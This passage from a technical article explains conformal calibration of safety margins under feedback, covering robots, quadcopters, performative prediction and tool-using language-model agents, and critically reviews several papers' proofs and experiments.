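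Smoothing in step 4 helps when the threshold overshoots. In the pedestrian example, each extra meter of radius lowers the required radius by 0.5 m, so errors halve every round without smoothing. If each extra meter lowered the required radius by 1.2 m instead, errors would grow by 20% per round and change sign each time. Smoothing with γ = 0.5 would then shrink the error to a tenth of its size every round, but γ = 0.9 would shrink it by only 2%. Smoothing can't help if each extra meter raises the required radius by more than a meter, because even a partial step then moves the radius away from the correct value.

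Binny and Dixit simulated robots crossing a circle. Only one robot used conformal margins in the two-robot runs, but all three did in the three-robot runs. A run counts as a miss at a given forecast horizon if the forecast error at that horizon ever left its region. Success means the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

| Robots (permitted misses) | Method | Misses | Collisions | Success |
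|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (15%) | No margin | not applicable | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 (15%) | One calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| 2 (15%) | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 (15%) | Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 (10%) | No margin | not applicable | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 (10%) | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 (10%) | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
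| 3 (10%) | Repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

The same calibration produced a margin that was far too large with two robots, and some runs ended in deadlock. When there were three robots, the margin was too small, and misses occurred at four times the permitted rate. An operator therefore can't assume that the old envelope will be conservative once the surroundings react to the agent.

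Binny and Dixit report an improvement of "up to 9.6%", which is the relative gain from 88.5% to 97.0% success, or 8.5 percentage points. This gain came from the version that also retrains the forecaster in every round. Without retraining, repeated calibration reduced the three robots' misses to about the permitted rate but didn't improve their success. That version stopped after four rounds, and when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the regions began to change again. They conclude that its equilibrium is unstable, so the contraction condition probably fails there.

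Early rounds can also be unsafe outside a simulator, because each would involve real pedestrians. With three robots and retraining, 71% of forecasts missed after the first recalibration and 27% after the second.

### When the quantile jumps

The first of the two assumptions, that the threshold is Lipschitz in the 1-Wasserstein distance, fails in simple cases. Suppose scores are 0 with probability 0.905 and 1 otherwise, so the 90% quantile is 0. Moving 0.01 of the probability from 0 to 1 leaves 0.895 at 0, and the quantile jumps to 1. The distributions are 0.01 apart, so the quantile has moved 100 times as far as the distribution. If the initial probability of a 0 score were closer to 0.90, a smaller move would cause the same jump, so no finite Lipschitz constant works for all distributions.

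Continuous scores don't solve the problem. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving the 1% of the probability just below 0.90 up by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.0001 but raises the 0.90 quantile by 0.005, which is 50 times as much. Moving a narrower slice makes the ratio larger.

Binny and Dixit justify the assumption with the Lévy–Prokhorov formula of Aolaritei and colleagues. But that formula both adds ε and raises the quantile's level by ρ, the share of scores that may change arbitrarily. The higher level causes the jump. In the first example, ρ is 0.01 and the 91% quantile of the old scores is already 1. The quantile is guaranteed to move by at most ε only if ρ is zero, meaning no score moves farther than ε.

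Using the ∞-Wasserstein distance repairs the proof, because it limits the largest movement instead of the average. The first constant is then at most 1 if the score changes no faster than the run does. But the second assumption becomes stricter, because it now rules out a small change in the margin causing a large change in even a few runs. A pedestrian who either crosses or waits can violate it, since a little more room from the agent may change the pedestrian's decision.

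### A margin for every change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, make this stricter assumption and obtain coverage after every update, not only at the equilibrium. Imagine that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meets the car under the old plan and under the new one. They assume that the two paths differ by at most β times the largest change in the car's controls. The score is the largest distance between the forecast and the actual path, so it can't change by more than the path does:

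new score ≤ old score + β × change of plan.

If a threshold q covers 90% of the old scores, then q plus this margin covers at least 90% of the new ones.

The margin depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius, which includes the margin. One way out is to search for the smallest radius that is large enough for the plan it produces, at the cost of solving the planning problem for each candidate. A faster way is to assume that the plan changes by at most L_U per meter of radius. With κ = βL_U, it is enough that

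r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

- r_new = (q + κr_old)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old,
- r_new = (q − κr_old)/(1 − κ) if q > r_old.

In one experiment, a quadcopter started with a radius of 8 m, and the measured threshold was about 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the next radius is (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.82 m. Going straight to 1.31 m would be risky because the other quadcopters might fly differently in response. The 3.82 m radius is the measured 1.31 m plus a margin of 2.51 m, which is κ times the 4.18 m reduction from the starting radius.

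An increase in the radius has to exceed the threshold by a margin, since the increase itself may provoke a reaction. If the radius is 1 m and the threshold turns out to be 1.2 m, the new radius has to be 1.5 m. If κ is 1 or more, the margin grows at least as fast as the radius, so no increase is sufficient. Decreases remain possible for any κ.

The first radius, r₀, must already be safe, and data from this method can't establish that it is. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest a radius large enough for any plan the agent might use. Each later update has a calibration-conditional guarantee that holds with probability at least 1−δ. They set δ to 0.05, so about one update in 20 could have coverage that is too low. Setting δ to 0.0025 per update makes all 20 guarantees hold together with probability at least 0.95.

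### When the radius settles

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' proof that the radius converges covers only κ below 1/3. Let e be the distance between the current radius and the equilibrium. They show that an update with an exact threshold leaves a distance of at most 2κe/(1+κ) after a decrease and 2κe/(1−κ) after an increase. They use the larger bound for every update, which guarantees that the distance shrinks only if κ is below 1/3. At the quadcopter's κ of 0.6, the bound allows the distance to triple with each update.

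The condition is stricter than necessary when thresholds are exact. Under the same assumptions, an update always lowers a radius that is above the equilibrium, but never past it, and raises a radius that is below the equilibrium to that point or beyond. The radius can therefore increase at most once, and every later update multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by at most 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 for any κ below 1 (0.75 at κ = 0.6). With estimated thresholds, sampling errors can push the radius below the equilibrium again, and the next increase magnifies those errors.

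In the pedestrian example, κ = 0.5 and the radius is 1.20 m. The measured threshold is 0.60 m, so the update with the margin gives (0.60 + 0.60)/1.5 = 0.80 m. This reaches the equilibrium in one step, whereas plain recalibration first drops to 0.60 m, which is unsafe.

### Tests with a pedestrian and with quadcopters

The first case study simulated a car and a pedestrian over 50 steps. The car repelled the pedestrian, more strongly at short range, and the forecast deliberately ignored this effect. Each episode used 1,000 calibration runs and a 90% coverage target. When recalibration included the margin, the radius shrank from its initial maximum to about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. Without the margin, recalibration led to nearly zero coverage in the early episodes, but coverage recovered once the radius settled. Two methods that calibrated only once kept a radius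 of about 0.54 m, and their coverage also fell sharply.

The faster formula gave almost the same result as the search for the smallest radius. In the fourth episode, the search gave a radius of about 0.80 m and the formula gave about 0.78 m. The formula should normally give the larger radius, because it replaces the actual change of plan with an upper bound. Its radius was smaller here, so κ may have been slightly too small.

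In the second study, a quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator, with 200 calibration runs per episode. Its radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m and then to about 1.02 m by the fifth update. The final radius is below the first measured threshold of 1.31 m, so the others must have strayed less from their forecasts as the quadcopter kept less distance from them. Its progress toward the goal, measured as a cumulative reward, rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

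This study is weak evidence for safety, because no method had collisions, even without a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behavior. They also report that recalibration without the margin ended at a larger radius than recalibration with it. If κ were at most 0.6, there would be only one equilibrium and both methods would approach it. Perhaps the method without the margin had not yet settled, or the true sensitivity was higher.

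The quadcopter study also used the largest of five separate thresholds, one for each neighbor. This guarantees 90% coverage of each neighbor, but coverage of all five together could be as low as 50%. Scoring each run by its largest error over all five neighbors would fix this without more data.

Cherenson and Panagou extend the method to teams with several kinds of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones. Each mission yields one score per kind. If five robots track a target and the operator tolerates one failure, the score is the fourth smallest of their five errors. A hundred missions count as 100 observations rather than 500, because robots on the same mission affect one another. Each kind of robot has its own margin and sensitivity, and every new margin must account for the changes in all the others. If no combination of margins works, the team returns to its initial conservative margins.

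Cherenson and Panagou also use the runs more efficiently. With 200 calibration runs, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, their exact binomial calculation puts the threshold at the 188th smallest score, while the formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues puts it at the 198th for the same guarantee.

### Coverage at equilibrium for one-shot predictions

Some reactions are all or nothing. A borrower either repays a loan or defaults, so bounding how far the outcome moves makes little sense. Research on performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes such reactions with probabilities instead. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines the subject as the shift in the data that follows when a predictive model is deployed. A distribution map D gives the distribution D(f) that results from deploying predictor f.

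A predictor is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. A stable predictor need not be the best one, since another might do better on the data it would itself produce. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) restates the standard conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable predictor. The loss must curve enough to determine the best predictor, and the data must not shift too much in response to a change in the predictor.

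Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* what coverage is possible at a stable predictor f*. Each prediction concerns a single outcome, not a whole run. They call a distribution map L-sensitive if the total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) is at most L times the distance between f and g.

Their transfer theorem applies to a predictor f at distance ε from f*. The operator deploys f, collects fresh data, and calibrates on it. Then

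coverage under D(f*) ≥ 1 − α − Lε.

The proof starts from the usual guarantee that calibrating on fresh data gives coverage of at least 1−α under D(f). Switching to D(f*) then lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is at most Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 90% set has at least 88% coverage at the equilibrium.

The first step holds for any L. A lender who deploys a fixed model, waits for borrowers to react, and then calibrates on fresh data has valid coverage for that model, even if retraining would never converge. The loss Lε arises only for a distribution that the lender has not sampled. This assumes that people respond to the predictor and not to the prediction set. The assumption fails for a robot whose margin is part of its policy, because changing the threshold changes the data again.

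### Two environments that look the same

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can guarantee informative sets with valid equilibrium coverage in every environment with sensitivity L ≥ 1, no matter how much data it collects. The proof uses two environments with a yes-or-no outcome, in which the operator publishes a forecast θ of the probability of yes.

- In the first environment, the true probability is θ + ε, capped at 1 − ε.
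- In the second, it is θ − ε, but never less than ε.

Both environments have L = 1, because the true probability moves by at most as much as the forecast. In the first, the outcome is always a little more likely than forecast, so retraining raises the forecast to an equilibrium of 1 − ε, where the answer is almost always yes. In the second, retraining lowers the forecast to an equilibrium of ε, where the answer is almost always no. For small ε, the only informative set with 90% coverage is {yes} in the first environment and {no} in the second.

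Suppose the operator has 1,000 observations and ε is 0.0001. The two probabilities differ by at most 0.0002, whatever the forecast. We can therefore pair the environments so that each observation differs with probability at most 0.0002, and all 1,000 agree with probability at least 0.80. A method that always excludes one answer must return {yes} at least 90% of the time in the first environment. It then returns {yes} at least 70% of the time in the second, where its coverage can't be much above 30%. A smaller ε gives the same result for a larger sample.

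If coverage is averaged over datasets, a method can reach 90% coverage in both environments without always returning both answers. For example, a method that ignores the data and returns both answers 80% of the time, {yes} 10% of the time and {no} 10% of the time has exactly 90% coverage in each, but the answers it excludes carry no information.

The theorem concerns uniform guarantees, where one method and one sample size work for every environment. The difficult pair of environments changes with the sample size, so the proof doesn't identify any single environment in which an operator must fail. If ε is fixed at 0.01, about 13,500 observations at a forecast of 0.5 are enough to tell the two environments apart 99% of the time. The operator can then work out the equilibrium and the valid set. A lender with L = 1.2 may likewise have a learnable market, but needs knowledge of that market to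 show it.

A sensitivity above 1 can also allow several equilibria. The operator then has to specify which equilibrium the coverage refers to, because a set that is valid at one may not be valid at another.

### The cost in data below the threshold

When L is below 1, feedback magnifies estimation errors. Suppose the true probability is a + Lθ when the forecast is θ. The equilibrium forecast is a/(1−L), so an error of δ in a becomes an error of δ/(1−L) in the equilibrium. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the magnification takes 1/(1−L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

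Mahrous and Di Pietro give a method that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, provided the loss is smooth, curves enough, and is well conditioned. The method retrains repeatedly, discards the early predictors, averages the later ones, then deploys the average and calibrates on fresh data. A second method doesn't need a smooth loss, but it needs 1/(1−L)³ times as much data, which is 8 times as much at L = 0.5 and 1,000 times at L = 0.9.

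They also claim that no informative method can beat the first rate, but their proof gives weaker support for this. In one of its two environments, the probability of yes at equilibrium is slightly below 0.90, so {yes} covers slightly too little and {no} covers far too little. Someone who knew this environment exactly would still have to return both answers, so the extra misses in the proof come from the requirement to exclude an answer, not from a lack of data.

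In a simulation with Gaussian outcomes, Mahrous and Di Pietro measured how much data their method needed to bring the excess miscoverage below two percentage points. For L between 0 and 0.7, the amount was close to 107/(1−L)² + 97.

| L | Observations from the fitted formula | Multiple of the cost at L = 0 | 1/(1−L)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 525 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1,286 | 6.3 | 11.1 |

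Because the requirement of 97 observations is fixed, moderate feedback requires fewer observations than the simple rule predicts. Another simulation confirmed that when the product Lε is small, it largely determines the loss of coverage. Up to Lε = 0.3, coverage at different values of L differed by at most three percentage points, and coverage never fell below the theorem's bound.

A more realistic test used a public credit-scoring dataset, with simulated borrowers who changed their data in response to the model. When ordinary conformal prediction was calibrated on borrowers who had not reacted, its coverage fell well below the 90% target as the reactions grew stronger. The new method's coverage stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were clearly wider.

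The experiments at the threshold are harder to interpret. In the pair of environments from the impossibility proof, with ε = 0.5/n, their method failed 74% of the time at 500 observations, 89% at 1,000 and every time at 5,000 or more. At the larger sizes, nearly all the failures were sets that contained both answers.

A separate experiment varied L from 0.7 to 1.2. The method returned both answers more often as L approached 1, which Mahrous and Di Pietro present as an illustration of the threshold. But at L = 0.9, one of the environments has an equilibrium probability of 0.15, so {no} covers 85%, {yes} covers 15%, and returning both answers is correct. In that environment, informative sets stop being valid just above L = 0.8 and become valid again at L = 0.99. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens at L = 1.

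### Measuring the sensitivity

All these results depend on a constant that the operator has to determine. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β from Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian, but the resulting value grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their pedestrian simulation, if the two stay at least 0.8 m apart, β is about 190. A change of 0.1 m/s in the car's velocity would require a margin of 19 m, although the car can't push the pedestrian farther than 5 m in the whole run. They therefore suggest estimating β and L_U by trying several radii and taking the steepest change observed. The operator then has to add the probability that this estimate is too low to δ.

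An operator can replay the same pedestrian against two plans in a simulator but not on a real street. The update needs only a weaker condition, that the radius required for 90% coverage rises by at most κ per meter of change in the radius used. An operator can estimate κ by running the agent with two radii and comparing the required radii that result. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and each radius gets 1,000 runs. The difference between the required radii then has a standard error of about 0.015 m. The estimate of κ has a standard error of 0.03 if the radii used are 0.5 m apart, and 0.15 if they are 0.1 m apart. A wide gap gives a precise estimate of the average rate of change but can miss a steeper change between the two radii.

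Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments, but L depends on the units. In their lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of credit scores. If the effect is 0.1 and the highest density is 4 when scores run from 0 to 1, L is 0.4. If scores in the same market run from 0 to 100, L is 0.004. A threshold of 1 is therefore meaningful only if the distance between predictors has a fixed interpretation, as it does for forecast probabilities.

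A more direct test of whether retraining will settle avoids this problem. The operator deploys two versions of the predictor, retrains each on the data its deployment produces, and divides the distance between the retrained versions by the distance between the original ones. A ratio below 1 suggests that retraining is a contraction, at least between those two versions.

Pilots can show that a reaction is strong, but they can't rule out a stronger one elsewhere. They also have to last long enough for others to react. A supplier may need months to notice that a purchasing agent accepts any price below its limit, and a one-week pilot would measure almost no sensitivity.

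If the measured sensitivity is near or above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro advise weakening the feedback instead of collecting more data. A lender could limit how strongly the score affects decisions, and a purchasing agent could keep its spending limit secret. An operator who can't weaken the feedback can keep the conservative radius r₀, provided that radius is safe for any plan the agent might use.

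## Building envelopes for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent's run is a sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. Conformal calibration works for such runs because a score can turn any record into a number. But a meaningful score is harder to find for text than for positions or prices, and agents change so often that there are few comparable runs to calibrate on.

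### What changes when a run is text

A robot's prediction error is a distance in meters, but text has no natural measure of distance. Whether two actions are equivalent depends on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, points out that two different database queries can return the same result, and that the same call can return different results after the environment has changed.

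Text has no natural volume either, and the number of possible runs in an envelope is astronomically large. Suppose a run has 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), each with two equally likely options. There are then about 10³⁰¹ equally likely runs, and any 90% envelope has to contain at least nine tenths of them. It is more useful to measure an envelope's size by what it rules out, such as certain tool calls or amounts of spending.

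A log records spending and tool calls automatically, but labeling a step as correct or incorrect often requires a person, a test suite or a second model.

Developers also replace the model, reword its instructions or add tools, and each change can make earlier runs unrepresentative. If an operator collects 50 runs between updates and discards the older ones, the threshold at α = 0.01 is infinite, because a finite one needs at least 99 runs. Reweighting the old runs by likelihood ratios rarely helps, because the ratio for a run is a product over every token the agent writes. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, it averages about 440 million for a 2,000-token run, and a million old runs are worth less than one new run.

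### Four possible scores

| Score | What "inside" means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the text | The agent's messages and calls were not unusually improbable | Harmful actions that are probable for this agent |
| Logged resource use | Spending, files and calls stayed within limits | What the agent did with those resources |
| Embedding distance | The text resembles that of past runs | Small differences in wording with large consequences |
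| Audited step failures | Reviewers found no more failures than in most past runs | Unusual steps that were correct |

The total log-probability depends heavily on length. If each token adds 0.5 to the negative log-probability on average, an ordinary run of 2,000 tokens scores about 1,000. A run of 200 tokens can be several times as surprising per token and still score lower. Lin and colleagues note that dividing by length reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. It can also hide a short anomaly in a long run. A strange 20-token command that adds 5 extra units per token raises the average of a 2,000-token run by only 0.05. Scoring a run by its most surprising call, as with the largest scaled error, keeps one strange command from being averaged out.

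An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The commands to delete a test database and to delete the production database may have nearly the same embedding, even though only deleting the production database would be a disaster.

The pattern of audited failures depends on how the auditor defines failure. Lin and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a built-in planner reports how far the agent is from its goal. They measured the correlation between success at one step and success at all earlier steps under three definitions of success. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.035 when a step only had to avoid moving the agent away from the goal, 0.178 when it had to be an action the environment allowed, and 0.395 when it had to make progress toward the goal. An operator can't compute a score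 based on audited failures until someone has audited the run, so the score can't serve as a limit during the run.

### A score for tool calls

Suppose the maintenance agent runs on a language model and has 30 possible calls, including "end the run". The operator counts which call follows which in the older batch of runs, where 970 calls came directly after an edit. The operator then adds one to the count of each possible call, so that none has an estimated probability of zero, which brings the total after an edit to 1,000. The rarity of a call is 1 divided by its estimated probability.

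| Call after an edit | Count in the older batch | Estimated probability | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 799 | 0.800 | 1.25 |
| Delete a file | 11 | 0.012 | 83 |
| Buy a service | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

A run's score is the rarity of its rarest call. The operator computes this score for the 199 calibration runs and takes the 180th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 250, the envelope contains every run in which each call had an estimated probability of at least 1/250, or 0.4%, given the call before it. A run can delete a file after an edit and stay inside the envelope, but buying a service after an edit takes it outside. Because ending the run counts as a call, a run that stops at an unusual point also gets a high score.

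Coverage is at least 90% if complete runs are exchangeable, even though the agent's next call depends on much more than its last one. A better model of the agent would give a smaller envelope. To report the size, the operator can count the calls that the envelope allows at each step. If it allows 6 of the 30 on average, a 20-call run has roughly 6²⁰ allowed sequences out of 30²⁰, or about one in 10¹⁴. "6 of 30" is less misleading, because the fraction of allowed sequences shrinks exponentially with the length of the run, as volume ratios do with dimension.

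This score ignores which file the agent deletes and how much a purchase costs. The operator could treat deletions of test files and production files as separate calls, though each finer category would have fewer past examples. The operator could also limit spending by dividing the rarity score and the earlier spending score by their 90th percentiles in the older batch and using the larger result. A newly installed tool has no past examples, so its first uses will usually put runs outside the envelope. This is useful for monitoring, but after a planned update the operator needs new runs.

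### Three targets of a guarantee

A guarantee for a language-model agent may say nothing about what the agent will do. For the maintenance agent, it could have any of these targets:

| Target | Example of a guarantee | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A set of proposed fixes contains a correct one in at least 90% of runs | A correct fix for each past task |
| Accepted failures | At most 8% of runs fail and are still accepted | A verdict on each past run |
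| Behavior | The next run stays inside the envelope with probability at least 90% | Logs of past runs |

Most published guarantees for these agents concern correct answers or accepted failures, and neither kind of guarantee lets us predict what an agent will do. A small behavior envelope can cover an agent that deletes the same wrong file in every run, because its behavior is easy to predict even though every run fails. An agent that always finds a correct fix may still do so in unpredictable ways.

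*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that consults a cheap model and an expensive one for up to four rounds, then returns a set of at most eight answers meant to include the correct one. A question counts as covered if the set contains the correct answer, or if no sequence of the agent's actions could have produced that answer. If 20% of questions are of this second kind, a 90% guarantee can hold while only 70% of the sets contain the correct answer. The method met its coverage target and cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-saving methods. It selects answers but does not limit unusual behavior.

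### Bounding the rate of accepted failures

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to whole runs. Each step has a risk score between 0 and 1, available while the agent is running. It might be a tool-error flag, or one minus the confidence that a retrieved document supports the answer. An auditor later labels each step as failed or not. The step scores s₁, …, s_T combine into a score for the run,

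S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T).

Step scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 give a run score S of 0.43. The labels combine by the same formula, so one failed step makes the whole run a failure. The system accepts the run if S is at most λ. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by searching again or passing the case to a person.

The method selects the largest λ that satisfies the conformal risk control rule, counting each accepted failure as a loss of 1. With 199 calibration runs and α = 0.08, the rule allows at most 15 accepted failures. If complete runs are exchangeable, the probability that the next run is accepted and fails is at most 0.08. The operator may also choose a lower λ after looking at the calibration runs, for instance to balance failures against interventions. A lower λ only removes accepted runs, so it can't add accepted failures.

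The formula for S penalizes long runs. Twenty steps with a risk of 0.05 each score 0.64, the same as one step with a risk of 0.64. The formula also overstates the risk if the same runs tend to fail at many steps. In the household experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the average success rates for the first 20 steps was 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no failed step among those 20. The guarantee still holds, because calibration corrects the threshold, but the rule may reject many good long runs.

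Opoku and Banahene argue that scoring only the final answer misses failures earlier in the run. Suppose 3% of all runs end in an accepted answer that is visibly wrong, and another 10% end in an accepted answer that looks right but relies on a failed search. The rate of accepted failures is then 13%, but calibrating on final answers controls only the 3%. Their definition of failure can be too strict, though, because one failed step doesn't always mean a failed run. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can retry a failed call and still succeed. An operator who cares only about the outcome should label the outcome directly.

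### How the rule performed under drift

Opoku and Banahene tested the rule with scripted agents and deterministic tools, without calls to a commercial language model. Three of the four tests below used SQuAD, a public collection of questions about short passages. Halfway through each test, retrieval became harder, and in some tests the tools also became less reliable. The table gives the share of all later runs that were accepted failures, for which the target was 8%.

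| Test | Final answer only | Retrieval only | Whole run, fixed threshold | Whole run, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | not tested | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieving a supporting passage | 31.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Answering and checking support | 12.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Agent loop with a counting tool | 35.5% | 14.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Scoring whole runs was enough to meet the target in the first three tests but not in the agent loop, the most realistic of the four. There, the fixed threshold accepted failures at nearly three times the permitted rate. Only the weighted version met the target, and it intervened in 86.4% of runs.

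The weighted version accepted 13.6% of runs, and accepted failures made up 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs were failures. An operator who reads "risk below 8%" as a statement about accepted runs would badly underestimate how often they fail. The rule was still selective. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the tasks, so at most 8.6% of runs could succeed, and accepted successes made up 8.1% of all runs. A rule that scored only the final answer accepted the same share of successful runs, but over six times as many failures.

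The weighted version gives a calibration run more weight the more it resembles current runs, for instance in its request, retrieved text and pattern of tool calls. Its guarantee is weaker. With probability at least 1−δ, the rate of accepted failures is at most α + LW, where W is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the weighted old runs and the current ones, and L limits how fast the failure rate can change with that distance. The weighted failure rate on the calibration runs also has to stay below α − ε, where

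ε = √[ln(m/δ) / (2n_eff)],

m is the number of candidate thresholds and n_eff is the effective sample size.

In the agent loop, the effective sample size averaged 321. With α = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, ε exceeds α with as few as four candidate thresholds, so the theorem can't certify any of them. The 5.5% is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

L is also uncertain. Opoku and Banahene estimate it by comparing pairs of periods in the calibration data and taking the 90th percentile of the slopes, so a tenth of the observed slopes were steeper. In a separate audit, the margin (L times the estimated distance, plus ε) had a median of 67.5 percentage points after the shift. Adding that to a target of 8% gives a bound of 75.5%, which guarantees very little. The actual rate was 0.3%, but the rule intervened in 97.7% of those runs. Opoku and Banahene present the margin as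 a warning that the calibration runs no longer fit, which is a reasonable use for it.

### Covering the correct labels at two stages

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies an agent that detects network intrusions. The agent first assigns traffic to one of five categories, such as normal or denial of service, and then picks one of four variants of the attack. Each stage returns a set of labels, and a run is covered if each set contains the true label for its stage. This whole-run coverage applies to the correct answers, not to the labels the agent will choose.

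Li fine-tuned six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, for two public datasets. Each stage was allowed a miscoverage of 0.05, half of α = 0.10. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, whole-run coverage averaged 92.7% and ranged from 89.4% to 96.2%. Li attributes the one result below the 90% target to ordinary variation between calibration sets.

Fewer than 0.1% of the sets contained more than one label, and the rest contained one or none. The second-stage models were too accurate for the chosen α. They were right at least 99.9% of the time on held-out data, so calibrating them to miss 5% of labels mostly meant discarding correct answers with slightly lower confidence. The sets therefore separated confident answers from less confident ones.

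The guarantee failed when Li moved the first-stage models to the other dataset's traffic without recalibrating them. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 sets contained the true label, although accuracy reached 78% in one case. The models had assigned probabilities near 100% on familiar traffic, so the thresholds for including a label were also near 100%. One threshold was 98.8%, but the true label's probability never exceeded 86.6% on the new traffic. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. An empty set can't contain the true label, so under exchangeability it could occur in at most about 5% of runs, and an operator could notice this failure without any labels.

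### When both stages fail on the same runs

The Bonferroni correction adds the stages' miss rates, so it counts a run twice if both stages miss. If the stages miss at rates p₁ and p₂, and both miss on a share q of runs, the exact rate of runs with a miss is

p₁ + p₂ − q.

Suppose each of two stages misses on 5% of runs. Bonferroni then gives an upper limit of 10% on the share of runs where at least one stage misses. If the correlation between misses is 0.298, the average in Li's experiments, both stages miss on 1.67% of runs and at least one misses on 8.33%.

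The correlation of 0.78 in an earlier version of the experiment was an artifact. The second-stage label just renamed the first-stage category, so the two stages failed together by construction. With a separate second task, the average correlation was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. The second correlation barely changed when different models handled the two stages, which suggests that some inputs are hard for every model.

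To use the overlap in a guarantee, an operator needs a lower bound on q from audited runs. The bound is above zero only if at least one audited run has a miss at both stages. If q is 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one. Getting the certified limit below 10% is a separate problem. If the true rate is 8.33%, the operator needs roughly 3,200 audited runs for a 95% chance of doing so at 95% confidence.

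The table gives the limits on runs with a miss, averaged over the 12 combinations. The small audits had 397 runs on one dataset and 109 on the other, and the large ones had 3,500 and 1,376.

| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 10.0% |
| Direct count of runs with a miss, small audit | 12.4% |
| Direct count of runs with a miss, large audit | 8.6% |
| Separate limits for the two stages, large audit | 10.6% |
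| Separate limits minus the certified overlap, large audit | 9.9% |

Li reports the direct count as 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni and the last method as 0.6% tighter, both relative to 10%. The last method certified an overlap of about 0.7 percentage points, but bounding the stages separately loosened the limit by 0.6 points, which offset almost all of that gain. Unlike the Bonferroni limit, however, the audited limits are calibration-conditional, so they apply to the agents in use.

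Overlap also explains only part of the gain from the direct count. On the dataset with strongly correlated errors, 4.8% of observed runs had a miss, rather than 10%. About three fifths of that difference arose because each stage missed about 3.4% of labels instead of the permitted 5%.

With three or more stages, the overlaps between pairs no longer determine the probability that at least one stage fails. Li constructs two cases in which each of three stages fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, yet that probability is 73% in one case and 96% in the other. Subtracting every pairwise overlap from the Bonferroni sum can also give a limit that is too low. If three stages always fail together, each with probability p, the result is 3p − 3p = 0, although the true rate is p. A valid limit subtracts only overlaps that link the stages without forming a loop, such as those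 between stages 1 and 2 and between stages 2 and 3.

Li designed these certificates for stages that different teams have already calibrated and that report only hits and misses. An operator who can record both stages' scores on the same runs should instead calibrate the largest scaled score across the two stages.

### Stated confidence as a risk score

The easiest way to get a risk score would be to ask the agent how confident it is. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking agents at every step for the probability that the run would succeed. The agents either answered 300 questions that required searching, with at most six steps per question, or did household tasks in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per task. The table gives the stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

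| Agent and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were far too confident late in a run, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 observations. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going near the limit is usually failing. The agents' estimates didn't fall enough to reflect this. Averaging over all steps can hide the problem, because early underconfidence offsets late overconfidence.

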